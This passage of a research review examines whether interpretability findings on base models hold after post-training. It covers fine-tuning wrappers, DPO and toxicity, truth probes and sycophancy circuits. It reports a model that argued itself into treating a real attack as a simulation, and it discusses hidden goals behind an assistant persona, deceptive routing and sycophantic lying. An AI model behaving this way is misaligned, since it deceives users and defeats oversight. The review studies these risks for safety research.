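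The essay's main example comes from an Anthropic report on hacking incidents during tests. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a software package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections. The essay suggests that training may have rewarded this kind of reasoning, since a model that decided the internet was real and held back would have earned no reward.

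If this is right, the assistant has no single disposition for a base-model study to predict, and good conduct in chat is poor evidence about conduct in long coding tasks. Anthropic reported that its most recent model stopped when it realised it was working in a real environment. *RL creates split personas* speculates that this model had received less reinforcement learning, and that more training in exercises that reward cheating would teach it to conclude that it was in a simulation too. If the model still stopped after that training, the result would count against the theory.

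Training could also distort the character gradually without splitting it. The model's concept of honesty might come to allow convenient half-truths, or the model might start gathering resources to finish tasks and end up treating them as a goal. The resulting character would have developed from one in the pretraining text but would no longer resemble any character there. Base-model features might then still activate in the chat model, but their original labels would no longer describe them accurately. Researchers could check this by taking an honesty direction from the base model and testing, at successive checkpoints, how well it separates the model's honest replies from its dishonest ones. A steady decline in accuracy would support the worry, and stable accuracy after heavy training would count against it.

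Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could make models less like their base models. They say PSM did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

### Could goals sit outside the assistant character?

PSM could be right about the Assistant but incomplete. Marks and colleagues ask how exhaustive it is, meaning whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's beliefs and goals would ever be surprised by the AI system's behavior. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster that people draw wearing a friendly mask. It holds that the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. At the other extreme, the operating-system view holds that the network only runs a simulation and every goal belongs to a character inside it.

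The router view falls between them. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which character to present, and the choice could serve a goal that none of the characters has. For example, if a company trained a model to keep users talking, the model might switch to whichever character held a particular user's attention, even though none of the characters had that goal.

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in networks that simulate no characters. Silver and colleagues (2017) trained networks to superhuman strength at chess and Go from random starting weights, with no human games. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that post-training a chat model will instead adjust an existing character. Post-training may teach relatively little that is new, and developers mostly train for behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person would already show,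 so adjusting the character is easier than building a new source of goals. The second reason would weaken if developers began training models for work that no person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

The evidence so far counts against the extreme views. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat format, it treated them as part of a programming notebook and continued the file. We might expect a network with strong goals of its own to pursue them outside conversations too. But one harmless prompt is a weak test of that, especially for goals the network would have reason to hide.

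A second experiment is harder to explain as pure text prediction. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task the model prefers, and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to complete the user's message rather than write its own reply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The base model usually gave each result about a 50% chance. Researchers studying only the base model would therefore have missed this preference, which post-training introduced and which appeared even outside the assistant's own replies.

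Supporters of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits leaked into the rest of the text, and supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has adopted the preferences. It would be more telling to find a consistent preference outside the Assistant's replies that conflicted with the Assistant's own, because leakage couldn't explain it. If careful searches across many models kept failing to find such a preference, the shoggoth view would lose much of its appeal.

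The router view matters most for tools built on base models. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know. Either way, the user gets the same false impression. A deceit probe built from pretraining text about liars could flag Alice's answer but might miss Bob's, because Bob isn't lying. Researchers could train one model of each kind and try the probe on both. If it flagged both, auditors would have less reason to worry about routers. If it flagged only the model playing Alice, then finding nothing in an assistant would be poor evidence that the assistant does not deceive its users.

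## Training experiments: the same model before and after fine-tuning

The persona selection model and competing accounts differ on how much post-training changes inside a network. Researchers can test this by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, using either one they fine-tuned themselves or one whose fine-tuning method is public. The first detailed studies found surprisingly little change. Later work on reinforcement learning and long reasoning found more, and the amount depends heavily on the training method.

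### A wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on tasks so simple that they knew exactly what the models had learned in pretraining. One task was to count how often a given letter appeared in a string of letters. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were for the letter a and only 0.1% for b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could answer correctly by learning to count b, or by using its existing ability to count a and adding one.

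The fine-tuned model learned the shortcut. It did badly on new strings without the fixed difference, and its accuracy at counting a's collapsed, as if fine-tuning had erased the skill. But a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's inner layers, and when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count a's again. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local addition a wrapper. If f is the old skill, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper, in this case "add one".

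They also retrained the model on its original task. When b had been common in pretraining, the model recovered the ability to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the shortcut case, this took 3,000 steps. A model that had learned to count b in pretraining and was learning a for the first time took 4,500, so the old skill helped, but not dramatically.

A second experiment used language models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. With one method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. A reader could not have told from the stories written before this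 retraining which model had learned the skill and only stopped showing it.

Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on something unrelated. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they retrained the models on the same skill they had suppressed. They also fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). When they used the higher rate and offered no shortcut, a model's attention pattern did change. So fine-tuning can produce wrappers, and probably often does, but a developer who uses a higher learning rate may get a different result.

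### Tracking objects in LLaMA-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of continuity in a full-sized base model, Meta's LLaMA-7B. They gave it texts that listed what was in each of seven boxes, starting with, for example, "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ending with "Box F contains the". The next word should be "apple".

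Using path patching, the method behind the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads. It works in four steps:

1. At the first "F", structure readers collect information about that part of the text.
2. At the second "F", position detectors use it to work out where in the list the matching object stands.
3. At the final word, position transmitters pick up this position.
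4. Value fetchers, also at the final word, use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.

For most of the route, the heads pass along a position in the list rather than the name of the box or the object, which the researchers had expected.

Prakash and colleagues then examined three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, made either by other developers or by themselves. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations shared by users, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic problems. In each model, they replaced the output of every head outside the original 72 with its average and measured how much accuracy remained. Random guessing among the seven objects would be correct 14% of the time.

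| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with LLaMA-7B's 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The base model's circuit accounts for most of the performance of all four models, while random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. A new search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B found larger circuits of 175 heads. These included nearly all of the original heads, and the added heads performed the same functions.

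To find out why arithmetic training had improved the tracking of boxes, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching:

1. They run Goat-7B on a text and save the outputs of one group of heads, such as the value fetchers.
2. They run LLaMA-7B on the same text, but replace the outputs of the corresponding heads with the saved ones.
3. They check whether LLaMA-7B now answers more accurately, and repeat the test for each group.

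Patching in Goat-7B's value fetchers alone raised LLaMA-7B's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching in the position transmitters also gave a substantial boost. This is much better evidence of continuity than finding the same heads active in both models, because it shows that LLaMA-7B's later layers could use the output of Goat-7B's heads. If fine-tuning had moved the information into a new format, the patching would have failed.

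The study covers one task and only attention heads. Vicuna-7B is the one chat model among the three, and its accuracy barely changed, so there was little pressure for training to alter this circuit. None of the three went through preference training or reinforcement learning. Prakash and colleagues nevertheless suggest that responsible development of base models could greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviours. That doesn't follow from a study of tracking objects in boxes, because the same ability would serve a helpful assistant and a malicious one equally well.

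### Preference training and toxic language

Preference training is closer to what developers do for safety. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, and then looked for what had changed. They focused on the MLP layers, whose output is a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = φ(kᵢ·x)

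Here x is the residual stream, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds to x, and vᵢ is the vector that the neuron then adds to the stream. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and selected the 128 neurons whose vᵢ were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these neurons raise the probability of swear words and insults.

For training they made pairs of continuations, one harmless (y⁺) and one toxic (y⁻). For each pair, DPO lowers the loss

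−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the harmless text becomes more likely, and the toxic text less likely, than they were in the original model. About 6,000 pairs were enough. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

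Yet the weights had hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the same direction), and the toxic vectors vᵢ were still there. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream, which made kᵢ·x smaller, so the toxic neurons responded less. The researchers say training bypassed the capability without removing it. They confirmed this with a small edit to the weights that restored toxicity to its original level.

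*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, corrected part of this explanation. The researchers repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, then set only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their activations after DPO. If weaker activation of toxic neurons were the main cause of the drop in toxicity, this change should have produced most of the drop. It produced 24% of it in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

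The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, for a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied over the changes in all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity, the toxicity scores fell below the DPO level in two models and came close to it in the other two. A large effect is not very surprising, since they chose these neurons by the direction of their change.

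The toxic vectors remain in all four models, so the central finding stands. But a researcher who judged the training by watching toxic neurons located in the base model would have missed at least three quarters of its effect. The simple explanation worked best in GPT-2 medium, the model used in the first study.

### Circuits under supervised training and reinforcement learning

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared two methods of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. They first used supervised examples and then reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded correct answers. In each version of the model, they searched for the circuit of attention heads that its answers depended on. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of all the heads in the model. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had 265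 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After RL, it had 296 and included 68%.

The researchers conclude that RL preserves circuits better than supervised training does, and they report that it also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. But a random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, so the 52% overlap after supervised training is barely above chance. For the RL version, chance would be about 51%. Either supervised training replaced nearly the whole circuit, or the search finds a somewhat different set of heads each time. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would show which explanation is right.

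"Preserves" may also be the wrong word. RL started from the supervised version, so heads that had dropped out of the circuit seem to have come back. The starting model was already a chat model, so the experiment shows how further training changes an assistant, not how a base model becomes one.

RL changed the model's output probabilities more than supervised fine-tuning did, even though it changed the circuit less. A developer therefore can't assume that small changes in a model's answers mean small changes in how it works.

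### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and they often backtrack by writing "Wait" partway through and trying something else. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning of the base model Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model.

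Ward and colleagues fed the same reasoning texts to the base model and the reasoning model. In each model, they averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked, then subtracted the average over all the texts. The two resulting directions were similar (cosine similarity 0.74). Steering the reasoning model with the base model's direction made it backtrack far more often, about as strongly as steering it with its own direction. When they steered the base model with either direction, it didn't backtrack.

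The direction does not simply make the word "wait" more likely, so it probably represents something more abstract that only the reasoning model has learned to use. It is at most part of the mechanism, since it is active across much of the text, often with no backtracking nearby. Ward and colleagues also studied only one pair of models. Still, the result shows how a study of a base model can produce a false negative. Someone who found this direction in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it only there would have concluded that it had nothing to do with backtracking.

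Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from new skills and how much from better timing. They built a hybrid for each of nine pairs of models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters:

1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's sentences, which sorted them into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
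2. For each kind of step, they found a steering vector that made the base model produce it.
3. They let the base model write the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the autoencoder identified the kind of step it was taking, and the researchers steered the base model with the matching vector.

They scored each hybrid by the share of the gap it closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

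Four of the reasoning models came from RL applied directly to a base model. Their hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average, although the researchers steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. On grade-school mathematics, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, its hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The hybrids for the four distilled models recovered only about a tenth of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. This fits the backtracking result from Ward and colleagues, in which steering the base model had no effect. The hybrid for the pair they studied recovered essentially none of the gap.

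How much the base model "knows" is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The researchers fitted the steering vectors to the reasoning model's choices of next token, and the reasoning model also decided when to steer, so the hybrid had considerable help from it. Control experiments partly address this objection. Recovery fell to between 20 and 28% when the researchers applied the right vectors in a random order, and the hybrid did worse than the base model when they used random vectors. The low figure for distilled models could also mean that the method failed to find suitable vectors.

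Recovery rates also varied with model size. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, the two smallest RL-trained models had rates of 83 and 95%, but the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models had rates of only 50 and 60%. Much of what RL did to the larger models, which most resemble the models people use, remains unexplained.

The training order may matter even more for assistants. QwQ-32B, which was trained on supervised reasoning examples and then with RL, behaved like the distilled models, with recovery of about 20%. Olmo 3 Think also had supervised training first. If that order is typical, the reassuring 76% figure applies to a kind of model that few people use.

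### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) approaches the question through outputs alone. It uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p each time, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while an RL-trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model solves 80% of them and the base model about 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves more than 99% at least once, while the RL-trained model still solves 80%. The study found this kind of reversal across several model families in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. It concludes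 that RL made correct solutions more likely but did not enable models to solve problems their base models couldn't, whereas distillation could.

The measure tends to overstate base models' ability in mathematics, where a lucky guess at the final answer usually counts as a solution. Other studies suggest that RL can teach models to combine skills in new ways. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7. After RL, the models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with structures that were not in that training. They stayed weak on some lopsided structures, however, so they had not learned a fully general method.

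*Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on problems made by joining two existing ones, so that the second depends on the first. The researchers then tested the models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. These results show that a model can get much better at combinations longer than any in its RL training. They don't show that the base models could never have solved these chains, because the comparison is between two kinds of RL.

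Whether such skills are truly new matters less for safety than it seems. If a dangerous task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises that to 95% per step, the model completes it 36% of the time. The model has gained no new skill at any single step, but it can now often complete a task that was practically impossible before. Researchers studying the base model could correctly find that it already had every component skill and still have no warning of this change.

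### What it means for safety that a mechanism survives

Researchers use "survives" to describe different findings. Lee and colleagues found that the weights had hardly changed. Prakash and colleagues found that the same heads still performed the same function. Ward and colleagues found that a direction was still present but had a new effect. Only Prakash and colleagues' finding is good evidence that an explanation of the base model's behaviour also applies to the fine-tuned model.

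Any survival of a dangerous mechanism after fine-tuning is bad news, but how much it matters depends on what access people have to the model. Jain and colleagues revived skills by retraining, and Lee and colleagues by editing weights, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. Users of a closed assistant can usually only write prompts. Lee and colleagues say their result explains why prompts can break an assistant's safety training, but they didn't test such prompts, so their explanation remains a plausible guess for closed assistants.

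When people want to rely on a mechanism, its survival through fine-tuning is only mildly reassuring. Post-training could leave a circuit for judging truth intact but add a wrapper that changes its result to match whatever the user seems to believe. The counting model was similar in that it counted the a's correctly but output a different number.

### From short training runs to agents

None of these experiments trained a model at length to work as an agent that uses tools over many steps. Most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most of the tasks had short answers that a program could check. Lee and colleagues stopped training after about 6,000 pairs of sentences, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues stopped after two passes through their data.

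Some of the continuity may come from these conditions. Lee and colleagues suspect that the weights barely changed because DPO, like many RL methods, penalises a model for departing from its original outputs. Developers can weaken or remove that penalty, as Rojas Nunez and colleagues did in their RL runs. Enough RL can build skills from nothing, as it did for chess and Go. The base model must stop being a good guide to the fine-tuned model somewhere between a few thousand examples and that extreme, but nobody has shown where.

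Outside researchers could answer this question using the Olmo 3 checkpoints. They could take a circuit from the base model and measure how much of the model's performance it accounts for after each later training stage. They could also transplant activations between stages, as Prakash and colleagues did between models. If the circuit's share held steady through RL, it would be more reasonable to extrapolate to longer training. If it fell steadily, findings from base models would stop applying after enough further training, and an agent with far more training would probably be beyond that point.

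## Comparing released base and chat models: knowledge, truth and agreement with users

The Olmo team releases a checkpoint from every training stage, but few other developers do. Meta, Google and Mistral publish base and chat versions of several models. Outsiders can compare the two versions to see the combined effect of a company's post-training, which they could rarely afford to reproduce. However, they can't tell which stage caused a difference, and they have to find prompts that suit both models.

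Two detailed comparisons use Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One examined knowledge, truth and confidence, and found little change between the base and chat models. The other examined agreement with a user's wrong opinion, and found mostly the same attention heads at work in both models, but with different strengths.

### Where the models keep facts

Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their chat versions and with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. To locate knowledge, they used the patching test described earlier, which replaces an activation in a false statement about Seattle with its counterpart from a true statement about Paris. The two statements must line up token by token, so the researchers kept only pairs that did, including 238 about cities for the Llama models. Each prompt began with four labelled examples, two true and two false, so that even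 a base model would continue with TRUE or FALSE.

The researchers patched every layer and position in turn and averaged the results over all the pairs. This gave a map of where each model's answer depended on the patched information. In both the base and the chat model, patching mattered at three positions: the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the two models' maps ranged from about 0.98 to 0.998 for Llama and was just as high for Mistral.

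These figures probably overstate the similarity somewhat. Before correlating the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so large areas of both maps match automatically. The remaining values can differ noticeably, as with statements of the form "x is smaller than y", where the two Llama maps differed by 0.5 at one location on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps are good evidence that both models draw on facts at the same positions, but weaker evidence that each location matters equally in both.

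Two models could also store a fact in the same place but in different formats, so Du and colleagues patched activations from one model into the other. Patching from base to chat almost always worked, while patching from chat to base often failed. They conclude that the chat model can still use the base model's representations of facts, but that post-training has added new ones that the base model can't use.

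A researcher who studied only the base model would know nothing about these new representations. Du and colleagues suggest that developers could work out corrections to a model's knowledge on the base version and then apply them to the chat version, but they didn't test this. If a developer used this approach to remove a dangerous fact, the edit might miss a representation that post-training had added.

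### A truth direction that carries over

For truth, Du and colleagues took the difference between average activations on true and false statements, as described earlier, and turned this direction t into a classifier:

p(true) = σ(h·t)

Here h is the residual stream at the statement's last token, at layer 12 in the Llama models, and σ is the logistic function. They found t using five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They also steered the models by adding t to make a false statement come out as TRUE, or subtracting it to do the reverse. For false statements, they measured the effect as

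effect = (D′ − D) / (1 − D)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before steering and D′ is the average afterwards. An effect of 1 means that steering made the model certain of the opposite answer. The table shows the results for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, using its own direction and the base model's.

| Test statements | Accuracy, chat model's probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering effect, chat direction | Steering effect, base direction |
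|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the chat model's own, and steered slightly better on five of the six sets. On cities, the base model's probe was more accurate on the chat model than on the base model itself, where it scored 81.1%. Mistral's base and chat models gave similar results. The researchers left out the supervised-only version because it did no better than guessing on these statements. These results are strong evidence that the truth direction carries over from base to chat.

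However, these are all short statements of simple facts, and most have no negations or comparisons. Truth probes have failed badly on statements that do. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. One of them, trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" in Llama-2-13B, scored 7% on "x is smaller than y", which is far worse than guessing and close to the 0% for a classifier that used only the wording. The equivalent probe in Llama-2-70B scored 55%. A direction can therefore transfer perfectly from a base model to its chat version and still measure something other than truth.

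The prompts, which give four labelled examples and call for the answer TRUE or FALSE, are also unlike what real users usually write. Du and colleagues used this format for steering but found the direction itself from bare statements, according to their appendix. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on bare statements don't transfer consistently to prompts that ask whether a statement is correct. The base and chat models may therefore share a direction when they process plain text, but the chat model may use a different one in conversation.

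### Confidence

Chat models are often more confident in their answers than base models, and less accurate about how likely they are to be right. Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons could explain this. These neurons are in the last MLP layer and have large output weights, but they hardly favour any token over another. They act through the final normalisation step, which rescales all the logits, so they can make a model more or less certain without changing its preferred answer.

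Du and colleagues picked out ten entropy neurons in each model. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared eight of them, and the Mistral versions shared nine. The weights of the shared neurons also had very similar properties, so they conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

This conclusion is too strong, because it rests on a comparison of the neurons' weights, not of how strongly the neurons responded to text. The inputs to entropy neurons could have shifted, as the inputs to toxic neurons did under preference training. A better test would be to copy the entropy neurons' activations from the base model into the chat model on the same text and measure whether the chat model's confidence changes.

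### How a user's opinion changes the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that make a chat model agree with a user's wrong opinion. They gave chat models multiple-choice science questions in three versions. In their example, the right answer is (D), helium:

1. In the plain version, the model sees the question and four choices, and answers D.
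2. In the opinion version, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model answers B.
3. In the swapped version, there is no opinion, but the labels of the two choices change places. Helium is now (B), so the model is right to answer B.

The answer changes from D to B in both the opinion version and the swapped version. An attention head that helps cause both changes is probably part of the ordinary process of finding an answer, while one that matters only in the opinion version probably carries the user's opinion. The opinion version alone would not distinguish these two kinds of head.

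Chen and colleagues copied activations at the final token from the plain version into each of the other two, and measured how much of the original preference returned:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_plain − Δ_changed)

Δ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

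In Llama's chat model, patching the whole residual stream had almost no effect on the swapped version until layer 17, where recovery jumped. In the opinion version, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the final token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

Individual heads follow the same pattern. From layer 17 onwards, the heads that matter in one version also tend to matter in the other. Chen and colleagues call these answer retrieval heads. Before layer 17 they found opinion heads, which have an effect only when the user has stated an opinion. They used only questions on which the opinion always changed the model's answer. When they replaced the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain version, the model gave the user's wrong answer only 13.5% of the time. In the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B,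 the opinion's effect was spread over more heads. Replacing the outputs of the ten strongest reduced the rate at which these models gave the user's wrong answer to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer that later heads use to look up the user's preferred answer. When the researchers patched an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as an answer retrieval head's output did. The pointer doesn't depend on the user naming a letter, since eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the user instead described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight were also the same when the questions had no lettered choices, and when the user proposed a wrong answer only after the model had given the right one.

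But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Disabling the opinion heads could therefore fix one kind of sycophancy while leaving another largely unchanged.

### The same heads in the base model

Chen and colleagues then looked for these heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They had to change the prompt, because a base model has no chat template and "I believe" assumes a user who is separate from the model. They replaced the opinion with the statement "The answer is (B)." They also retested the chat model with this wording but kept its template.

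| Heads | Shared among the ten strongest | Correlation of effects | Mean effect in base model | Mean effect in chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads (early) | 7 | 0.68 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Answer retrieval heads (late) | 9 | 0.96 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

A researcher who studied only the base model would have found nearly all the answer retrieval heads and measured their effect correctly. They would also have found most of the opinion heads but understated their mean effect by 56%. They might have dismissed the opinion heads as minor, because in the base model these had less than half the effect of answer retrieval heads. In the chat model, the two kinds had about equal effects.

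Some of this gap may come from how Chen and colleagues chose the heads. The means for opinion heads cover the ten that were strongest in the chat model, and heads selected for being strong in one model tend to look weaker in another. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a regression across all the early heads gave a slope of 1.33. Combined with the correlation of 0.68, this implies that the heads' effects varied about twice as widely in the chat model as in the base model (1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 2).

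The difference in format is a more serious problem. Only the chat model's prompts used a template, which could have caused some of the increase that Chen and colleagues attribute to post-training. They could check this by giving the chat model the same plain-text prompts as the base model. The changed wording also makes the test less relevant to sycophancy. Even with no user to please, a base model given the text "The answer is (B)" should predict B next, because documents usually don't contradict themselves. Finally, the base comparison covers only one pair of models.

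Even if post-training did double the effect of the opinion heads, the chat model might not agree with users more often, because recovery is a share of the total change that the opinion causes. A head's share can grow because the opinion has more influence, or because the same influence passes through fewer heads.

### Which model gives in more often?

To compare how often base and chat models give in to misleading cues, researchers need a prompt format that works for both. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five base models and their chat versions the same prompts, each containing a cue towards a wrong answer, such as a casual suggestion or a wrongly labelled example. Llama's base model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for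 the chat model. Three of the other four base models also switched far less often than their chat versions. The researchers concluded that post-training was largely responsible for the models' tendency to follow these cues.

Three months later, three of the same researchers came to a very different conclusion in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). They point out that most base models can barely answer questions in chat format, so they have few right answers to abandon. When Llama's base and chat models both read plain text, the base model gave in on 75% of the questions that both could answer, and the chat model on 58%. Post-training significantly reduced the rate in four of six pairs. It seemed to raise the rate in OLMo-2-7B, from 33% to 43%, but the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers.

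The October result is more convincing because it compares the models on questions both can answer correctly, in a format both can process. It shows that a base model can have weaker opinion heads than a chat model, by Chen and colleagues' measure, and still follow wrong suggestions more often. Because users write in chat format, the result doesn't show how often the assistant follows their wrong suggestions.

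The rate also depends on the developer's training recipe. Meta's chat model and Tulu 3, an openly documented model from another developer, both start from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer, and found that the increase was 0.15 to 0.16 smaller in Meta's model than in Tulu 3. Because the two assistants share a base model, no study of that model alone could have predicted this difference.

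Post-training can also strengthen the effect of cues even when it doesn't reward agreement. The last stage for Tulu 3 and OLMo-2 was reinforcement learning in which a program checked the model's outputs to determine the reward. Cues had more effect after this stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, although the increases were modest, at most 0.12 in probability. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the researchers then swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved the size of the cue's effect in each version 61 to 73% of the way to that in the other. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed how these layers directed attention, which a list of the heads involved wouldn't show.

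### Can a truth probe catch an assistant agreeing?

If the truth direction survives post-training, a developer might hope to use it to flag replies that the model itself represents as false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by asking models science questions, then asking again after adding a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. The paper counted a reply as sycophantic lying if the model switched from its first answer to the user's.

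In the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements transferred well between five kinds of truth, including scientific facts, logic and fiction. But they scored about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lying, barely better than chance (0.5).

Post-training seems to be part of the reason. In a comparison of base and chat models, probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A developer who tested such a probe on the base model would expect it to be mediocre at detecting these lies in the assistant, when it would actually be little better than chance.

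This result is compatible with the close match that Du and colleagues found between the two models' representations of simple statements. Post-training can preserve those representations while changing how the model represents its own sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues also found that a probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophantic lying, worked well. The chat model therefore contains the information, but developers need examples of sycophantic answers to find it.

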